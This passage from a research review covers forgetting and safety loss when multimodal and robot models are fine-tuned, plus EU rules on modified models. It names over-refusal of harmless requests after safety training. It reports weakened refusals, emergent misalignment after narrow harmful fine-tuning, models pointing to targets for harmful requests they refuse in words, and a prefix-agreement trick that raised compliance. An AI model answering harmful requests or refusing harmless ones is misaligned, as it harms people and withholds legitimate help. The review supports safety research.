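Responsibility is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model through a company's online service, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified a model, so the customer's fine-tuning may count as the company's own. *EU Commission* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, adds that fine-tuning by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computation it uses. The provider's existing duties then continue.

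Separate rules apply to complete AI systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a company building an AI agent on someone else's model must obtain the model's documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its risk management. But that documentation describes the model before the company fine-tunes it.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that, from December 2027 at the earliest, providers of high-risk systems will have to declare the level of accuracy users can expect. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system takes over the provider's duties. Retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the original assessment did not plan for it.

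The Act sets no numerical threshold for a substantial change. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a case in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Whether a change like that requires a new assessment is a legal judgement.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, discuss an alternative to counting computation, in which regulators could compare the abilities or individual answers of the old and new models and judge the modification by how much they differ. This test could catch a loss of refusals after even a short fine-tuning run. It need not require much computing, since *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* puts a full audit at minutes to hours of computing for training procedures like its own. An outside auditor's main difficulty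 would be getting access to the models.

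## Forgetting and safety in multimodal models and robots

A multimodal language model takes pictures as well as text. Developers usually build one from two existing models, an image encoder such as CLIP's and a language model, and join them with a small connector. The encoder turns a picture into a list of feature vectors. The connector converts these into vectors of the kind the language model uses for words, and the language model reads them together with the question. In the 2023 version of LLaVA, a widely studied open model, the connector is a single matrix W:

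picture tokens = W · encoder features

Fine-tuning can damage any of the three parts, and freezing one protects only that one. If the encoder is frozen while the language model changes, the features stay the same, but the language model may no longer map them to the right words. If the language model is frozen while the encoder changes, it receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. This is the same mismatch as between an old head and changed features, except that the head is now a language model with billions of weights.

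In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained different parts of a newer model, LLaVA-OneVision, on five tasks in a row: naming bird species, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in pictures and reading clocks. They then retested it on eight general benchmarks, on which it had averaged 76.4% before this training. The table shows the changes in points, averaged over three task orders.

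| Part trained | Gain on each new task | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Connector | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Its attention matrices only | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Its small networks only | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Its small networks, last layer frozen | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Training the language model with the encoder frozen caused 23.3 points of forgetting, compared with 10.8 points for training the encoder with the language model frozen, though the model learned much less in the second case. Forgetting also depended heavily on which matrices in the language model were trained. Freezing the last layer of each block's small network, which writes the result back into the token, reduced forgetting from 15.7 points to 2.1 and hardly slowed learning. The best choice of matrices varied between models. When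 only the attention matrices were trained, LLaVA-NeXT lost 7.7 points, while Qwen2.5-VL gained 0.6.

Training on text can also affect how a model handles images. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) reports what happened when a model that both interprets and generates images was fine-tuned on text. Training on medical abstracts or Welsh did not harm the model's other abilities. Training on poetry at the strongest settings shifted its visual understanding, although its knowledge and language scores stayed level.

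### Testing a multimodal model as an image classifier

Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied the before-and-after test from vision research to multimodal models. In their procedure, called EMT ("Evaluating MulTimodality"), they showed the model a picture, asked it to pick one name from a list of classes, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the reply matched the correct label.

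They first compared several multimodal models with their own vision encoders, then fine-tuned LLaVA on one dataset at a time for three epochs. They kept the encoder frozen and trained either the connector alone or the connector and LoRA corrections to the language model. The table gives accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
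| CLIP encoder, using class names | 77.4% | 95.4% | 76.0% | 78.9% |
| LLaVA before fine-tuning | 57.0% | 56.7% | 34.5% | 14.1% |
| MNIST, connector only | 98.0% | 9.3% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, connector and LoRA | 99.7% | 7.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, connector only | 17.1% | 92.2% | 36.2% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10, connector and LoRA | 2.8% | 94.6% | 3.1% | 17.9% |
| CIFAR-100, connector only | 17.9% | 31.5% | 83.9% | 22.6% |
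| CIFAR-100, connector and LoRA | 0.3% | 2.5% | 92.2% | 14.1% |

LLaVA classified images far less accurately than CLIP, although it received features from the same encoder. This comparison measures how much of the encoder's ability the combined model can use. Zhai and colleagues found a similar gap in nearly every model they tested and call it catastrophic forgetting, even though the encoder had lost no ability and the language model had never been able to classify images.

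The fine-tuning runs test forgetting directly because they compare the same model before and after training. On every dataset outside the training data, training both the language model and the connector did more harm than training the connector alone. But a little fine-tuning could help: after one epoch of connector training on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.1% to 33.9% on miniImageNet. By the third epoch, both had fallen well below these peaks. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the first epoch improves the match between images and text, before the model starts to overfit.

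The test images were a random fifth of each dataset's training images, so the high scores on the fine-tuned dataset may partly reflect memorisation. This doesn't affect the scores on the other datasets.

### Wrong answers and badly worded ones

After learning the digits in MNIST, LLaVA described a picture of an airplane as "The airplane is 8." GPT-3.5 marked this wrong. In an appendix, Zhai and colleagues try another way of scoring, in which CLIP's text encoder compares the reply with the ten class names and the closest name counts as the answer. By that method, "The airplane is 8" is correct. The choice of method changes the CIFAR-10 results enormously:

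| LLaVA fine-tuned on | GPT-3.5 as judge | Closest class name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 68.1% |
| MNIST, connector only | 9.3% | 80.9% |
| MNIST, connector and LoRA | 7.0% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-100, connector only | 31.5% | 45.3% |
| CIFAR-100, connector and LoRA | 2.5% | 41.1% |

After connector training on MNIST, accuracy falls by 47 points under the stricter scoring method but rises by 13 when answers are matched to the closest name. The model could evidently still recognise the objects but had learned to answer with digits. After training on CIFAR-100, accuracy falls under both methods, but with LoRA the loss is 54 points under the stricter method and 27 under closest-name matching. Closest-name matching is too lenient for judging a chatbot because it gives credit for nonsense, but it better measures what the model can still recognise.

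The replies also suggest that visual information survived. A model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has a "dog" class, called 95% of French bulldogs and 74% of Arctic foxes "dog". It had lost the specific names but still grouped similar-looking animals together.

In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) used a linear probe to test whether LLaVA-1.5-7B still held the information needed to classify images. When asked what an ImageNet picture showed, the model gave the right class 22.8% of the time. The best of several methods for extracting an answer reached 47.6%. A linear probe on the language model's last layer scored 77.1%, compared with 85.2% for a probe on the CLIP encoder. Some of the information was therefore lost between the encoder and the last layer, but much more was still present and not used in the model's answers.

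Training only the connector on ImageNet raised the model's accuracy to 85.7%, level with CLIP's probe. Zhang and colleagues also found that the model did better on classes that had appeared more often in its training data. Both results suggest that LLaVA scored low mainly because it had never learned to name the classes, so the accuracy gap between a multimodal model and its encoder is a poor measure of forgetting.

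Some visual information may still disappear when developers train the encoder for multimodal use. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) tested how well features at different depths could divide images into regions. Features from the language model's best layer did better than those the connector passed to the model, but on three tasks they did worse than features from the original SigLIP encoder, before multimodal training.

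Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of answering habits. While training a model to count, they periodically asked it to caption ordinary pictures and recorded how much probability it gave to number words. The more this probability rose, the more accuracy the model lost on the general benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.84 across methods and training steps). One affected model wrote the caption "There are 2 photos in the photo". Some of the lost accuracy returned when the model then learned a different skill, even though the new data didn't include the benchmark tasks. This recovery is stronger evidence than the correlation that answering habits contributed to the loss, because the model is unlikely to have relearned the benchmark tasks from unrelated examples. The recovery was only partial, so a bias towards numbers may not explain the whole loss.

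*LLaVAFlow* (2026) objects that Zhai and colleagues tested only classification. Losses are also large on other tasks. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026) reports that a Qwen model fine-tuned with LoRA on one medical dataset lost over 50% of its performance on that dataset after it was fine-tuned on a second from a different field of medicine.

### Refusals after training on pictures

A multimodal model usually inherits its refusals from the language model inside it. Training on pictures and harmless questions can weaken those refusals, as Qi and colleagues found when they trained a Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) checked whether released multimodal models had the same problem. They gave each multimodal model and the language model it came from the same text, without pictures.

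The table shows the share of requests that each model answered. AdvBench contains harmful instructions, and XSTest contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous.

| Model | AdvBench | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.3% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, built on it | 6.5% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| The same, trained on filtered data | 5.8% | 22.5% | 83.1% |
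| Vicuna-13B | 0.4% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, built on it | 2.1% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| The same, trained on filtered data | 1.7% | 6.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2, built on it | 19.0% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

All three multimodal models answered more unsafe requests than their language models did. They also answered more safe requests, so training had made them more likely to answer in general.

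A classifier flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe, and Zong and colleagues retrained the models without them. The smaller model still answered 45 of the 200 unsafe requests in XSTest, while the corresponding Vicuna model answered 19. The larger model answered 13 and its Vicuna counterpart 11, a difference too small to be evidence of a loss of safety. But when the researchers told the models to begin their answers by agreeing, the larger LLaVA model answered 63.5% of the AdvBench instructions and its Vicuna counterpart 49.8%.

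The retraining experiment is the best evidence here that mostly harmless image-text data can weaken refusals, but it doesn't prove that the pictures are responsible. LLaVA's training data also included ordinary text conversations, and the classifier probably missed some harmful examples. Training Vicuna on the same text without the pictures would separate the effect of the pictures from that of the text. The models date from 2023, and the size of the loss may be different in newer ones. But the more recent loss of refusals in Kimi-Audio suggests that the problem also affects later models.

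Removing the flagged examples reduced unsafe answers more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Before filtering, the 7B model answered 31.0% of the unsafe XSTest requests when trained with LoRA and 26.5% when fully fine-tuned. After filtering, it answered 21.5% and 22.5%. Zong and colleagues conclude that the LoRA model had learned more from the few harmful examples.

As a remedy, they built VLGuard, a set of about 3,000 safety examples based on 2,000 pictures. Developers can mix it into the original training data or train on it afterwards, with some ordinary examples to limit over-refusal. In their tests, both approaches made the models much safer with little loss of helpfulness.

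### Why a text-only safety test can miss problems

Testing a multimodal model without images makes it easy to compare with its language model, but may understate how unsafe it has become. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on a narrow set of harmful examples and then asked it unrelated questions. They measured learned misconduct, a case of emergent misalignment, rather than forgetting, but their results show how much the test format can matter.

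Gulati and Raval had another AI model score each answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100, and kept the worst of three answers to each question. The original model scored 1.37 on questions about images. After fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 128, the average was 70.71 on images and 41.19 on text alone. At rank 8, it was 39.12 on images but only 1.19 on text, so a text-only test of that model would have shown almost no misalignment.

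The image and text tests used different questions, so the images may not account for the whole gap. The paper also reports a score of 39.12, with the same margin of error, for two different training conditions, and one of the two may be a mistake. The difference at rank 128 doesn't depend on that score.

### When refusal depends on the form of the answer

Many multimodal models can answer by marking a location in a picture with a point or a box. A robot can then reach for the marked object, or a program can click on it. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 15,401 harmful requests about pictures, wording each request once to ask for an answer in words and once to ask for a location.

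Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.0% of requests for direct harm when asked to respond in words, but 9.7% when asked for a location. All five models in the study refused less often when asked for a location, across all three kinds of harm tested. The smallest gap was on direct harm, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93.6% of requests for words and 74.1% of requests for a location. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning first, and that reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of the requests that relied on social stereotypes, yet the model marked a location for more than 99% of them.

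These are the models as released, so this comparison doesn't show that they forgot how to refuse. Shayegani and colleagues think safety training teaches refusal in words, while training on locations teaches only how to give coordinates. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on different mixtures of safety examples, with the encoder and connector frozen. The first two columns show refusals of direct-harm requests, and the last shows refusals of harmless requests in a separate test, MOSSBench.

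| Safety examples used | Refusals, asked for a location | Refusals, asked for words | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.7% | 78.0% | 15.3% |
| Mostly locations, some words | 96.5% | 92.9% | 24.7% |
| Words only | 1.8% | 86.5% | 27.3% |
| Locations only | 94.2% | 95.6% | 55.0% |

Refusals learned for locations carried over to words, but not the other way round. When the safety examples were in words only, the model became slightly less likely to refuse a request for a location than it had been at the start. A likely reason is that the training mixture still contained ordinary examples of marking locations, which always rewarded the model for giving a location. If so, the drop is a case of harmless data weakening refusals.

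The full mixture barely changed the model's ability to locate objects (from 65.5% to 65.4%) but raised refusals of harmless MOSSBench requests by 9.4 points. Shayegani and colleagues call this increase modest compared with an earlier result by Rong and colleagues, in which training a related Qwen model on VLGuard raised such refusals from 21% to 95%. Zong's finding that VLGuard has almost no downside may therefore not hold for newer models.

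### What robot training does to vision

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Developers make one by fine-tuning a multimodal language model on recorded demonstrations. They hope the VLA will keep the original model's general knowledge, so that the robot can fetch an object that never appeared in the demonstrations.

OpenVLA, the model used in several of these studies, represents each movement as seven tokens, which replace rarely used entries in the language model's vocabulary. Training on about 970,000 robot demonstrations changed both of its vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The demonstrations cover many tasks and robots but comparatively few kinds of scene.

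Dey, Zaech and colleagues (2024), in *ReVLA*, tested how OpenVLA's training had affected DINOv2. They froze the encoder and trained new output layers to estimate the distance to each part of a picture. The original DINOv2 features gave detailed depth maps. With features from OpenVLA's version, a simple linear layer gave maps without detail, and a more powerful one gave the same output everywhere. The output layers were trained from scratch for each encoder, so a mismatch with old output layers can't explain the failure. However, they published only example pictures, which don't show how large the average loss is.

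They then moved the encoders back to their original weights in steps while the rest of the model continued to train. At each step they used a weighted average of the old and new weights, as WiSE-FT does, but they ended with the original weights alone. The gradual change gave the language model time to adapt to the restored features. In simulated tests with unfamiliar objects and distractions, the resulting model improved on OpenVLA by 77% at grasping and 66% at lifting.

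In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller change in features. After they fine-tuned OpenVLA on 1,400 further demonstrations, a linear probe's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell only from 79.88% to 77.48%. Because they started from OpenVLA itself, this drop measures the effect of a little extra robot training, not the damage from OpenVLA's original training.

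Their other test compares OpenVLA with Prismatic, the multimodal model it came from. Each scene contains several boards with different symbols. OpenVLA has to put a carrot on the board named in the instruction, while Prismatic is given a still picture and has to output that board's location.

| What the boards show | Prismatic | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69% | 69% |
| Odd and even numbers | 45% | 43% |
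| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% |
| Weather symbols | 63% | 32% |
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% |

OpenVLA might recognise a symbol and still fail to act on it, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. A failure to act is a less likely explanation for the other losses, though, because OpenVLA matched Prismatic on colours and every test requires the same movement. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that OpenVLA retained colours because robot demonstrations often involve them, unlike weather symbols.

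*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-VL-4B was trained only on robot data, its score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, so it is weak evidence of what the model could still see. Adding an equal amount of ordinary picture questions to the training data did not prevent the decline.

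### Protecting the vision of a robot model

The evidence on freezing the encoder conflicts. *MAPS* (2025) describes freezing parts of the original model as simple and effective, and ReVLA worked with its restored encoders frozen. But when Kachaev and colleagues froze OpenVLA's encoder during fine-tuning, the robot succeeded in at most 5% of attempts in each of 13 tests with changed conditions. They attribute this to a mismatch between the encoder's fixed features and the parts of the model still being trained. ReVLA had more opportunity to overcome such a mismatch, since it trained for 100,000 steps on about 73,500 demonstrations, while Kachaev and colleagues used 1,400 demonstrations.

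Kachaev and colleagues got better results with a penalty that keeps features in the middle of the language model similar to those of a separate, frozen vision model. The penalty raised the probe's accuracy to 82.13%, above the starting point, and improved the robot's success rate in 12 of the 13 tests. On the boards, it helped with colours and shapes but did little for the other symbols.

Another approach changes the training data. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewrote robot movements as ordinary language, so that the new task looked more like what the model already did. LoRA was then enough to teach the model the new task. They report that the model could still answer questions about pictures, and that in more than 800 trials on a real robot it could handle new tasks and follow instructions in several languages.

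### Learning one robot task after another

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers used sequences of ten simulated tasks to train two large pretrained models, GR00T N1.5 and Pi0, and several small models that had not been pretrained. They measured forgetting as the average drop in a model's success rate on a task, from just after it learned that task to after it learned each later one.

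When training also included about 20% of the data from each earlier task, GR00T forgot 2.7 points and Pi0 improved slightly, while one of the small models forgot 24.5 points. With 2% of the data, the large models forgot roughly 10 to 20 points and the small ones 40 to 50.

The models lose their resistance to forgetting when they don't rehearse old data. On one set of tasks, GR00T then forgot 75.2 points and Pi0 forgot 69.6. With elastic weight consolidation, which stores no examples, they forgot 76.6 and 60.8 points. Pretraining only partly explains the good results with rehearsal. With 20% of the old data, a version of Pi0 trained from scratch also did not forget, but its average success rate was 65.5%, compared with 86.3% for the pretrained version. Pretraining made more difference to retention when there was less old data to rehearse.

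Some lost skills came back after a few steps of retraining, as in the language models with spurious forgetting. But these experiments test only whether a robot remembers the tasks it practised, while Dey and Kachaev tested what the model had learned about the visual world before robot training. A robot could remember every practised task and still put the carrot on the wrong traffic sign because it had lost that earlier knowledge.
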